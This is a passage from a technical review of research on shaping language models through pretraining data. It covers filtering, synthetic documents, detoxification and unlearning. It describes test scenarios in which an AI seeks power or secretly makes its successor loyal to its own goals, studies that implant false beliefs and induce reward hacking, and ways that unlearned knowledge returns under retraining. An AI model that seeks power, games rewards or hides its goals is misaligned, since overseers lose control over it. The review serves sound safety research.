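Tice and colleagues used q = 0.5 in their continued training run. Their filter for discussion of AI flagged 9.3% of documents, so p / (1 − p) is about 0.10 if those documents were of average length. This makes the factor in front of the squared gradient about five times larger for adding than for removing. Unfamiliar documents also tend to have larger gradients than text the model already predicts well, which makes the difference larger still.

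### Documents about how AI systems behave

Tice and colleagues tested their models on 4,174 short scenarios that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from articles, podcasts and a textbook on AI safety. Each scenario offers two actions, one that respects the developers' wishes and a "misaligned" one that would help an AI keep or gain power. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can give the successor the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Every model answered each question in eight formats, using four wordings with the options in both orders.

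For the additive arms, language models wrote about 2,800 documents for each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts. In these documents, an AI faces a similar situation and acts well. The models wrote about as many in which it acts badly. Both sets include news stories, research papers and science fiction, and explain why the AI rejected the other option. The models wrote no documents for the 1,503 textbook questions, so results on those questions show whether the effect carries over to scenarios outside the added text.

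For the subtractive arm, the filter removed any document that contained a common AI term or the name of an AI company or fictional machine, such as HAL 9000, as well as any that paired a word like "robot" with a negative word like "kills". The researchers tuned the filter to catch all 230 examples of such writing that they had labeled by hand, accepting many false positives.

The main comparison was between models trained on the filtered corpus, on the unfiltered corpus alone, and on the unfiltered corpus with each kind of document mixed in throughout. Other models shared the unfiltered model's main stage of training and received the documents only in mid-training or only in the billion-token continuation after it. Every model then received the same assistant post-training, with about 4 billion tokens of conversations followed by training on pairs of better and worse responses.

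The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The post-trained models had no system prompt, the standing instruction that usually sets out how an assistant should behave.

| Training data | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 |
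| Good conduct added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 |
| Good conduct added in mid-training | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Good conduct added in continuation | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 |
| Bad conduct added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 |
| Bad conduct added in mid-training | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 |
| Bad conduct added in continuation | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 |

Filtering lowered the base model's rate of misaligned choices on the article questions by 14 points, and adding documents throughout training that describe good conduct lowered it by 36 points. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had trained on almost no text about AI in high-stakes situations, so it had little to base its choices on. The added documents describe what an AI does in such situations and why.

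Filtering the text and adding good-conduct documents helped only slightly more than adding the documents alone. A base model trained with the documents throughout chose the misaligned action 4.2% of the time with the filter and 9.2% without it. After post-training, the filtered model did slightly worse, at 15.6% compared with 13.2%. A developer who wants this kind of conduct therefore gains little from the filter once the documents are in the corpus, and has little reason to imitate the filter by continued training.

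### How closely late insertion matches insertion throughout

The continuation took only about 240 steps, with a learning rate that peaked at three quarters of the original maximum and fell to zero. It used 500 million tokens of synthetic text, compared with 5.5 billion for the models that had documents throughout training. Even so, it moved the base models further in both directions than inserting the documents earlier did.

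A share like the removal fraction can measure how well the continuation imitates the longer treatment:

A = (unfiltered − continuation) / (unfiltered − added throughout)

For good conduct, this gives (44.7 − 0.9) / (44.7 − 9.2) ≈ 1.23 in the base models, so the continuation overshot its target. After post-training, it gives (34.9 − 15.2) / (34.9 − 13.2) ≈ 0.91. When a system prompt told the post-trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was 9.4% for the continuation and 9.3% for insertion throughout.

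The effect of adding documents late wore off more in post-training. The continuation's rate rose from 0.9% to 15.2%, while the rate for insertion throughout rose by only 4 points. Tice and colleagues attribute such rises to their post-training data, which covered misuse and toxic language rather than deception and power-seeking. That would affect both models, so the continuation's larger rise suggests that the late documents had produced a less durable change. The post-trained models' rates then held fairly steady through another 728 million tokens of training on quiz questions and Python code.

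After post-training, documents inserted in mid-training did worse (24.2%) than the same documents in the continuation (15.2%). They made up 1% of the text in mid-training and half in the continuation. The difference in results fits the role of q in the formula, but that doesn't explain why the rates were much closer before post-training.

The imitation failed for bad-conduct documents. Inserting them throughout training lowered the post-trained model's rate by 8 points, from 34.9% to 26.9%, while inserting them in the continuation raised it by 11 points. Tice and colleagues think early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for post-training to target. A developer who used the continuation to predict the effect of these documents in pretraining would have got the wrong sign. Documents added late reliably have a large effect, but not always the effect they would have had earlier.

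### What the experiment leaves open

None of the models was made by continuing to train the unfiltered base model on text without discussion of AI. The experiment therefore shows the effects of filtering from scratch and of adding documents late, but not whether continued training on filtered text could produce the 14-point drop. Testing that would take two more training runs from the base model, one on filtered mid-training text and one on ordinary mid-training text. A removal fraction of 9%, the earlier rough estimate for 50 billion tokens, would lower the rate by only 1.2 points. The standard errors are one or two points, so detecting such a small drop would require longer training or a more sensitive measure, such as the model's probability for each option.

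The additive arms also lack an ordinary continuation as a control, but the good-conduct and bad-conduct continuations can serve as controls for each other. They had the same length, learning rate and share of replay, yet their base models ended up at 0.9% and 73.5%. The team trained each model only once, but neither rewarming nor chance differences between runs can explain a gap that large.

The filter's smaller effect is less certain. With two options, guessing gives 50%, and the unfiltered base model's 44.7% isn't far from that. Always picking the first option would also give 50%, because each question appears in both orders. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position, so part of the filter's apparent benefit could come from a weaker position preference.

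Answering two-choice questions is also very different from acting in real tasks. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when Tice and colleagues told it to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when they told it to answer as a misaligned AI would. So capable models can easily tell which answer is misaligned, and a small model may have learned mainly which kind of answer goes with the words "AI assistant". The textbook questions reduce the worry that the models memorized particular scenarios, but Claude wrote both sets in the same format.

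The content of the added text also matters. The team tried two collections of stories in mid-training, one of which consisted of old novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion. Both worked much less well than the documents written around the test scenarios. Many of the stories' tokens described plot and scenery, and their AI characters rarely faced comparable decisions. Good-conduct documents also did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. All four models from the main comparison became misaligned in this way after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, including the one with good-conduct documents added throughout.

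General abilities fell slightly. After post-training, the unfiltered model averaged 49% on seven tests, compared with 45% for the model trained with good-conduct documents throughout and 47% for the model given them in continued training. On MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, the unfiltered model scored 53% and the model with continued training on good-conduct documents scored 47%. Continued training on bad-conduct documents gave a score of 52%, so extra training alone probably doesn't explain the loss.

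### Do models use the facts they are given?

Most of the evidence on how deeply documents added late in training change a model comes from synthetic document fine-tuning. In this method, a language model writes many documents that treat a claim as true, and another model trains on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* that the method could insert all but the most implausible claims.

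*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested whether models act on such claims or merely repeat them. For each claim, the researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including its background and consequences. A language model used this description to plan, write and revise different kinds of documents. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a tag at the start of each synthetic document, the model tended to bring up the new claim when answering unrelated questions.

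One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The trained model used the false temperature when asked to write code for a smart oven, a task very different from the training documents. It also used the claim in rough estimates several steps removed from it, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Training on varied documents taught the model to apply the claim in these ways much better than training on paraphrases of the original description did.

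The researchers then challenged the models on the false claims. They told each model that it had been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the error in a passage that assumed the claim, and had another language model argue against the claim over four turns. For most claims, the models kept to the false version, and sometimes they tried to persuade the other model. When the researchers put the claim in the prompt instead of training on it, the models often gave it up.

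Success depended on what the model already knew. The 24 claims ranged from ones about events after the model's training data ended, which nothing in that data contradicts, to obvious falsehoods such as gravity following an inverse cube law, which held up worst. Slocum and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers of a model's internal activity, to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements in an 8-billion-parameter model. The probes identified most of the falsehoods but missed all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier recent events.

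This pattern suggests that adding a fact late in training is easiest when it doesn't have to displace another. Even when the addition succeeds, the model can retain the old fact. In a similar experiment with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the common advice of 350°F appeared in the model's reasoning, but it still settled on 450°F. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as wrong when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues measured how firmly a model holds a new belief. They didn't test whether an attacker could extract the old one, so their results don't establish that the correct facts are gone.

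Later work supports the view that added documents have broad but limited effects. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on synthetic documents with the relevant false facts stated in its prompt, so that it would learn to adopt whatever facts a prompt contained. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the trained model abandoned its beliefs in long arguments more readily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* examines a related method, fine-tuning on conversations that express liberal or conservative opinions. The model's answers shifted less on questions further from the training topics, although the training still affected some practical tasks.

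Documents can also change a model's behavior without demonstrating that behavior. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on text that discusses whether Claude exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The models then exploited such flaws more or less often, depending on the text, though the researchers call this work preliminary. Anthropic has since described training on synthetic documents in line with its written principles for Claude, along with example responses and reinforcement learning. All three helped reduce misaligned behavior in tests unlike the training data.

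### Trying to remove knowledge by adding false facts

If adding is much easier than removing, a developer might try to replace unwanted knowledge with errors. O'Brien and colleagues tried something close to this with false biology papers. The papers came in two versions, and the team mixed each into the mid-training data of a filtered model.

The milder version was meant to look plausible to a non-expert. It replaced numbers, organisms and technical terms with wrong or invented ones, and described the anthrax bacterium as cone-shaped, for example. The stronger version kept the subject of each paragraph but filled the text with school-level vocabulary about cells. Its example passage calls anthrax a "mitochondrial virus", since this version was meant to read as partly nonsense.

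Neither version convincingly improved on filtering alone. When the researchers attacked the models by training them on real papers, the models trained on false documents learned slightly more slowly, as measured by multiple-choice questions. On the other tests, the false documents made no difference or raised the models' scores. The researchers had expected better results because Wang, Griffin and colleagues had used synthetic documents for unlearning in a small demonstration.

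O'Brien and colleagues offer another explanation besides the hints in the test questions. They created each false paper separately, without a shared account of the false biology, so the papers probably never taught the models a coherent set of wrong beliefs.

The contrast with Slocum and colleagues' method makes this explanation plausible. Their 40,000 documents about cake all pushed the model towards the same answer, 450°F. If a thousand virology papers each give a different wrong answer to the same question, their gradients point towards different answers and partly cancel. The gradients towards the papers' vocabulary and style still point the same way, so the model learns those most consistently.

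The experiment also provides little evidence about overwriting, because the models had never learned most of the real biology. A model trained on unfiltered text would have learned correct answers that compete with the false ones. Evidence from implanted facts suggests that it might learn to give the wrong answer while still retaining the right one.

In a smaller experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on answers that complied with harmful requests but gave useless instructions. This training did little to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts or other attacks meant to get around a model's safety training.

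A more consistent set of false documents would require a lot of text. At 40,000 documents per fact, covering just the 1,076 cloze questions in the biology test would take 43 million documents. At about 740 tokens each, the average length of the documents Tice and colleagues generated, that would be 32 billion tokens before adding any web pages, or 8 billion with only 10,000 documents per fact. Somebody would also have to list the facts in advance and invent a consistent false version of each, whereas a filter can remove a paper without anyone knowing which facts are in it.

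## Do a model's dispositions shift under filtered training when its facts stay?

Filtered training seems to shift a model's dispositions, which are its tendencies to behave in certain ways, such as writing abusive text. After a short run of further training on some of the least toxic pages on the web, the language model GPT-2 wrote toxic text without a prompt about a quarter as often as before. But for more than half of toxic prompts, it still wrote toxic text at least once in 25 attempts.

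### Why a tendency might move when a fact doesn't

Suppose a model writes in one of two modes, civil or abusive, and chooses the abusive mode with probability a. Training adjusts a through a single number s:

a = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A civil document adds −log(1 − a) to the loss, because the model can produce it only in the civil mode, which has probability 1 − a. One training step on that document lowers s by ηa, and a step on an abusive document raises s by η(1 − a). If 4% of the corpus is abusive, these changes cancel on average when a is also 4%.

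Once the abusive documents are gone, *a* starts to fall at once, because every civil page trains the model to choose civility and nothing pushes *a* back up. The model's knowledge of how to be abusive, such as which words insult whom, stays the same, because only abusive documents train it. Facts about virology are like that knowledge, since a page about cell biology doesn't train the model to answer virology questions differently.

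Each civil document lowers s by less as the behavior becomes rare. While a is small, 1/a grows by about η per document, so falling from 2% to 1% takes twice as many documents as falling from 4% to 2%, and a never reaches zero. The behavior is also easy to bring back, because when a is 1%, one abusive document raises s as much as 99 civil ones lower it. Real models have no single switch, and the preceding text strongly affects what they write next, so an abusive prompt should still bring out abusive text even after filtered training has made it rare elsewhere.

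### Continuing GPT-2 on its least toxic text

The oldest direct test of the shortcut is a detoxification experiment in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues scored about 8 million web documents with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates the probability that a reader would find a text rude or disrespectful. They then trained the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) further on 151,915 documents from the least toxic 2%, for three passes at a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. For comparison, they did the same with the most toxic documents.

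The test used the first halves of 100,000 web sentences as prompts, and each model generated continuations of up to 20 tokens. The table shows the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, meaning it had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more.

| Method | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-2) | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Further training on the least toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
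| Further training on the most toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |
| Further training on random text with toxicity labels | 26% | 44% | 84% |
| Raising the scores of non-toxic words | 31% | 39% | 80% |
| Blocking a list of offensive words | 27% | 43% | 81% |
| PPLM | 5% | 17% | 49% |

Only PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity as it generates text, did better than further training on non-toxic text. The comparison favors PPLM because it got only 10 attempts per prompt, as each attempt took 14 seconds instead of 0.2.

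The model's general predictions hardly changed. Perplexity on ordinary web text rose from 18.04 to 18.57 after the non-toxic training and to 18.53 after the toxic training, each a rise in loss of about 0.03. But without a prompt, the model trained on non-toxic text produced toxic text at least once in 9% of sets of 25 attempts, and the model trained on toxic text did so in 93%. A small change to the model as a whole was therefore enough to shift this disposition greatly, as the hypothesis predicts.

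The experiment lacks an unfiltered control. The run on random documents comes closest, but the researchers labeled each document as toxic or non-toxic and then asked the model for non-toxic text. The labels should have lowered toxicity, so plain further training would probably have left it at 26% or higher. Most of the fall to 9% therefore seems to come from the choice of text.

But Gehman and colleagues selected text much more aggressively than a toxicity filter does. They kept only the mildest 2% of a corpus, whereas a filter removes the worst few percent and keeps the rest. Their run is partly an additive intervention, since it trains the model on only unusually inoffensive writing. Ordinary web text with the abuse removed would probably have a weaker effect per document.

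Perspective API also measures toxicity imperfectly. Its labels matched the researchers' on 80% of a sample of GPT-2's output, and it tends to overrate the toxicity of text that is in African American English or mentions minorities. Some of the measured drop in toxicity could come from the model mentioning minorities less often.

### Larger models and earlier starts

*Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (Wang et al., 2022) extended this kind of training to models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters. Models of different sizes trained on the same corpus were about equally toxic, but the larger ones took more effort to detoxify. Training on text that the models had generated themselves worked better than the existing alternatives, even with a third less text. For large models, training only small added layers, called adapters, gave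 a better balance between low toxicity and good general predictions than training the whole network.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested whether it matters when training starts to shape a model's behavior. They trained GPT-2-sized models on 3.3 billion tokens and tried several ways of using a toxicity classifier, including filtering. The most successful was conditional training, in which they put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence in the training text, then prompted the trained model for "good" text. Used throughout training, this method lowered the average toxicity score of the model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

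They also took ordinary models that were 50% or 90% of the way through training and applied each method only to the remaining text. None of these late runs matched conditional training from the start. In a parallel test on personal information, such as email addresses, conditional training throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 when starting halfway and 0.0023 when starting at 90%. So starting late gives worse results for dispositions too, even when half of training remains.

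These late runs include filtered continuations, and the same study has models filtered from the start and models trained normally to the end. Those are nearly all the models needed to calculate a removal fraction for toxicity. The study's main results are for conditional training, but starting early tended to help more with methods that worked better overall. Filtering was the best or second-best method at reducing unwanted text, so late filtering probably fell well short of filtering throughout.

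GPT-2 and the small models in Korbak and colleagues' study are now mainly of historical interest. *UniDetox* (2025) tested a more recent method similar to the shortcut, using GPT-2 XL to produce text designed to detoxify any model trained on it. The same text made three models with about 7 billion parameters less toxic, without being adjusted for each one. Ordinary text sampled from GPT-2 XL also made these models less toxic, so some of the benefit credited to clean text may come from further training on almost any bland text. This is another reason to include an unfiltered control.

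### When filtering from scratch backfires

As expected, filtering from the start shifts a base model's dispositions further than continued training on filtered text does, but later training can erase or reverse that advantage.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and used classifiers to rate web text for harm from 0 to 5. They then trained the models to act as assistants, using data that included examples of refusals, and fine-tuned them on school math problems. Such fine-tuning often weakens safety training even though the data is harmless. Afterward, a model pretrained only on text rated 0 complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for one pretrained on raw text.

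The researchers' explanation is that the filtered model hadn't learned how to respond to unsafe patterns because it had never seen them. They got better results by changing how the harmful material appeared. Adding moderately harmful pages, rewritten to explain the risks, lowered the rate to 33.6%. Synthetic refusals based on the worst pages lowered it to 25.1%, and educational text about why such things are wrong lowered it to 20.0%. Finally, they inserted a warning marker into harmful text and steered the model away from continuations likely to contain it, which lowered the rate to about 8%. When they introduced the marker only in fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%.

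The five-point rise from filtering is much smaller than these improvements, and keeping only text rated 0 also removes a lot of mildly sensitive material. The result is stronger evidence that a strict filter failed to help here than that filtering does harm.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner comparison in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained one-billion-parameter models on the same C4 web text, already filtered for offensive content, plus varying amounts of posts from the forum 4chan. These posts made up 0% to 25% of the corpus, with two models trained on each mixture. The table compares the models trained with no 4chan text and with 10%, using a sample of 3,000 of Gehman and colleagues' prompts. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100.

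| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on example responses | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse responses | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without treatment, the clean model is clearly less toxic than the model trained on 4chan, so filtering did lower toxicity. After any of the treatments, the 4chan model is the less toxic of the two, by a small margin with fine-tuning on examples and a large one with training on pairs.

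Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from directions that correspond to toxicity. Li and colleagues think this works better when pretraining included some toxic text because the model then represents toxicity more distinctly. In a toy network with more features than dimensions, a feature that was rare in training shared its direction with others, and it became more distinct with more training examples. Steering against a feature that shares its direction also disturbs unrelated features. In the language models, simple classifiers trained on internal activity recognized toxic text slightly more accurately if pretraining had included 4chan.

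The 4chan model's toxicity of 7.1 under strong steering looks less impressive because steering raised its loss on ordinary web text by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. Steering also reduced the success rate of an automated search for prompts that elicit harmful answers, to 38.5% in the 4chan model and 46% in the clean one. With 200 test prompts, the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

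Both studies suggest that filtered continuation might have an unexpected advantage. The model has already learned a representation of abusive text, and the filtered training makes it produce abuse less often without erasing that representation. This might make the model easier to train as an assistant than one filtered from the start. Neither team tested this, and further training might also blur the representation.

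### Does filtering work for knowledge but not for tendencies?

To explain why their biology filter held up against attacks when filters for toxic text did poorly, O'Brien and colleagues tested several of Maini and colleagues' models. The filtered models weren't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the unfiltered ones, and prompts containing a few examples of bad behavior could still make them behave badly.

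O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the difference lies in what the filter removes. Knowledge of virology is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus, so a model that never saw that part can't produce it. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests don't require precise knowledge, and a model can pick them up from almost anywhere. On this view, exposure to bad examples helps a model avoid bad behavior, but it doesn't help keep a model ignorant of virology.

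The medical experiments in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* fit the distinction. The researchers trained models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. A model whose pretraining had excluded medical tokens refused about twice as many health questions as an unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the other questions. It had apparently learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That wouldn't work for toxicity, because abusive sentences mostly use words the model has seen in harmless contexts. Removing knowledge can also make behavior harder to control, depending on how the filter works. A model filtered by whole documents instead of by tokens refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

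Other results also weaken the distinction between knowledge and tendencies. Filtering lowered the toxicity of base models in Korbak and colleagues' experiments and the rate of misaligned choices in Tice and colleagues' base model. So filters can affect tendencies, although later training or an attack may undo the effect. Some knowledge is also easy to restore, as the experiments with Rust and viral proteins showed.

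The better predictor may be how much a model can learn about the missing material from the remaining text, which Marosi and Antal call τ. Toxicity probably has a high τ, because filtered text still contains anger, quoted insults and descriptions of cruelty. Specialist laboratory technique probably has a low τ. This would explain why Rust, which has much in common with other programming languages, behaves more like toxicity than like virology. Nobody seems to have estimated τ for toxic text, but researchers could do so by filtering at several strengths.

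Filtering from scratch works best on specialist knowledge, while the shortcut of continued training on filtered text barely affects such knowledge and most readily shifts tendencies. Both results arise because a little text can change a tendency, which also makes the tendency easy to change back.

### Do models return to their old habits?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models behave like stretched springs, and call the effect elasticity. When further training disturbs a model, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to the size of that dataset:

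(size of dataset) × (change in the model's divergence from it) ≈ the same value for every dataset

If the model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on one billion tokens of something else, a small disturbance would damage its fit to the second dataset 500 times as much as its fit to the first. The model would therefore seem to return to its pretraining behavior.

In one experiment, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behavior, either safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. During the second stage, performance dropped quickly at first and then leveled off. Models trained on more good examples started higher, fell faster and ended lower. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

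The fast drop can be explained without a pull towards pretraining. In the two-mode model, an abusive example has its strongest effect when the model assigns abuse the lowest probability, so the most civil model changes fastest. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), working within the elasticity framework, similarly attributes reversion mainly to examples with large gradients, where the model's predictions differ most from the new data. But this doesn't explain why models with more good examples should end up worse than the others.

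In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues saved checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained later checkpoints on responses from earlier ones and earlier checkpoints on responses from later ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier responses gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096. But the earlier responses may simply have been easier to predict, so the lower loss isn't clear evidence that models tend to return to their earlier behavior.

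*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an effect of fine-tuning that elasticity, the pull towards the pretraining distribution, can't explain. Researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, then reversed the training until the model's behavior was back at its original level. Its predictions on the first fine-tuning dataset still showed signs of having trained on it, so a model can return to its old behavior while its weights remain changed.

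The theory is hard to apply to filtered continuation because it assumes that the datasets have distinct, independent distributions, whereas filtered web text is nearly the same as the text the model first trained on. Ji and colleagues also tested elasticity only on fairly small fine-tuning sets, and their proof relies on an assumption about how probability is distributed within each dataset. The effects of a continuation of several billion tokens should be more durable than those of a few thousand examples of safe answers, but they didn't study one that long. They consider cleaning the data before pretraining effective but too expensive.

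### A lower rate is not an inability

Gehman and colleagues' figures show how much a low rate can leave behind. Without a prompt, every attempt has the same chance of being toxic, so a chance of 9% in 25 attempts means a rate per attempt of

1 − (1 − 0.09)^(1/25) ≈ 0.4%

compared with 1.6% for the original GPT-2. That is a real improvement for somebody who reads a few outputs. But in 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one toxic result is 1 − 0.91⁴⁰, or about 98%. A service with millions of users would see such text every day.

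People looking for toxic text can also find it faster than they would by chance. Gehman and colleagues found 327 prompts that led every model they tested, including the detoxified ones, to write something with a toxicity score of at least 0.9. Some of these prompts were innocuous, such as a sentence that broke off after an opening quotation mark. Korbak and colleagues had another language model search for difficult prompts over ten rounds. Models shaped throughout pretraining did much better than ordinary ones, but their scores worsened with each round and did not level off. On personal information, the search took ten rounds to make a model shaped throughout pretraining behave as badly as one shaped late in training did after one round.

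Gehman and colleagues asked whether a language model can ever fully "forget" toxic text through further training, and suggested that the model may have memorized such text or that the text may be especially memorable. But even a model trained on filtered text from the start can still produce toxic text. Li and colleagues' clean model scored 31 on the toxicity prompts, and without steering, the automated search got harmful answers from it 80% of the time, compared with 82% for the model trained on 4chan. A model that can still write abuse after continued training on filtered text may therefore be close to one filtered from the start, whereas a model that can still answer virology questions isn't.

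A fair test would compare how often the two models produce toxic output on the same prompts, then how many abusive fine-tuning examples each needs to reach the original model's rate. Asking both models virology questions as well would directly test whether a single round of continued training had changed the model's habits but not its factual knowledge.

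## What can be added to the continuation to make the knowledge go?

Several methods fall between filtered continuation, which starts with all of the original model's weights, and training from scratch, which uses none of them. Developers can suppress the topic before they continue training, damage the weights so that training has to rebuild them, or prepare for the removal during the original pretraining. Suppression takes the least compute, but ordinary further training can undo it. Damaging the weights works better when it destroys more of the original model, but rebuilding then takes more compute.

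### Suppressing the topic first

Two widely used suppression methods work on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) scrambles the activations on forget-domain text. It trains the model to minimize

‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + w·‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's activation there, u is a random direction, and c and w are settings. The first term pushes activations on all virology text towards the same random vector. The second keeps activations on other text close to h₀. RMU usually changes only a few layers, so most of the weights that encode the topic don't change.

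Circuit breaking also keeps the activations on retain text close to their original values. On forget text, it trains the model to produce activations at right angles to the original ones, so that later layers can't extract the same information. O'Brien and colleagues applied it to their unfiltered model by training small added matrices at six layers. Before any retraining, it suppressed biology knowledge about as well as filtering did, scoring slightly lower on the multiple-choice questions and slightly higher on the cloze questions.

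Then they trained both kinds of model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with the same settings they had used to attack models with biology papers. The circuit-broken model quickly regained its ability to answer the biology questions, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The circuit-broken model can't have learned the answers from the articles, because the filtered models learned none from the same text, so it must have had the knowledge already.

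A filtered continuation uses text much like WikiText, so it could also bring suppressed knowledge back. It would probably do so faster, because O'Brien and colleagues trained on WikiText with a learning rate of only 2 × 10⁻⁵, a fifteenth of their pretraining peak.

Other unlearning methods have the same weakness. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) describes a model that had unlearned the news articles in MUSE but had also become worse at answering questions in general. Training it on ordinary instructions and answers, which almost certainly didn't include the articles, restored both its general ability and its knowledge of the news. *BLUR* (2025) tested retraining texts at different distances from the removed topic, including college-level biology written by Claude for a model that had unlearned bioweapons-related papers. All the texts reversed the unlearning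 to some extent, and closer ones generally reversed more of it. That is a problem for a virology filter, which leaves cell biology in the corpus. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes the reversal to similar syntax instead. If that is right, also filtering out neighboring topics wouldn't solve the problem.

Peleg and colleagues report an exception. Facts removed by their method, JensUn++, did not return when they trained the model further on retain data. However, they removed narrow topics, such as the Challenger disaster, and used fairly short training runs. Removing a whole scientific field and then continuing training for billions of tokens would be a harder test.

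Developers could also suppress the topic after the filtered continuation instead of before it. This keeps the continuation from undoing the suppression, though anyone who downloads the weights still can. Suppression is still useful as a second layer. When O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to their filtered models, the models could no longer use biology papers supplied in the prompt, which filtering alone had not prevented. No combination of defenses held when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the papers.

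### Matching a never-taught model is not enough

Suppression methods usually leave a model behaving differently from one that never learned the topic, so a closer imitation of such a model might be more durable. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by giving the model a perfect example to imitate.

They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a never-taught model on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the never-taught model's probabilities for every next token, on text in both languages. The training minimized the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

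Σ p(token) · log [p(token) / q(token)]

where p is the never-taught model's probability and q is the bilingual model's. The divergence is zero only when the two agree on every token, and it fell close to zero. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to match the never-taught model in the same way.

All three models now behaved almost identically. The team then trained each on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, at ten learning rates, and used the best result for the attacker at each point. The formerly bilingual model learned Korean quickly, but the model that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the never-taught model. The same thing happened in 300-million-parameter models that were supposed to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

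The formerly bilingual model would have a removal fraction of about 1 on any test of its outputs, yet it had kept what it needed to relearn Korean.

Starting from random weights also worked when the teacher was an unlearned model instead of a never-taught one. Lee and colleagues made some of these teachers with MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it reads forget-domain text. A hundred steps of MaxEnt training raised the bilingual model's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, but its loss on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. In the best cases, new models trained on the outputs of unlearned teachers resisted retraining almost as well as never-taught models.

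This method needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data because the teacher's outputs replace a filter. Training the new model took as many steps as pretraining, though, so the method saved labeling but not compute.

### Damaging the weights and rebuilding them

To reduce the compute, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which destroys only part of the original model. First they suppress the topic with a method such as MaxEnt. Next they copy the suppressed model and damage the copy's weights:

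θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

N is random noise of the kind developers use to initialize a new network, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. The copy is intact if α is 0 and is a new random network if α and β are both 1. Finally, the copy is trained to match the undamaged suppressed model until it recovers at least 95% of that model's performance on retain data, or until it has made one pass through the pretraining corpus.

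The two-weight example shows how this can remove what a filtered continuation leaves behind. The weights (2, 3) encode general biology and virology. With α = 0.6 and no noise, they shrink to (0.8, 1.2). Training on the retain example restores the first weight to 2 but leaves the second at 1.2, so the model answers 3.2 on the virology example instead of 5. Its squared error is 1.8² = 3.24, compared with 9 for the never-taught model, which gives

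R = 3.24 / 9 = 0.36

More generally, R = α² in this example, so only a complete reset removes everything. Weight decay does the same thing, but much more slowly.

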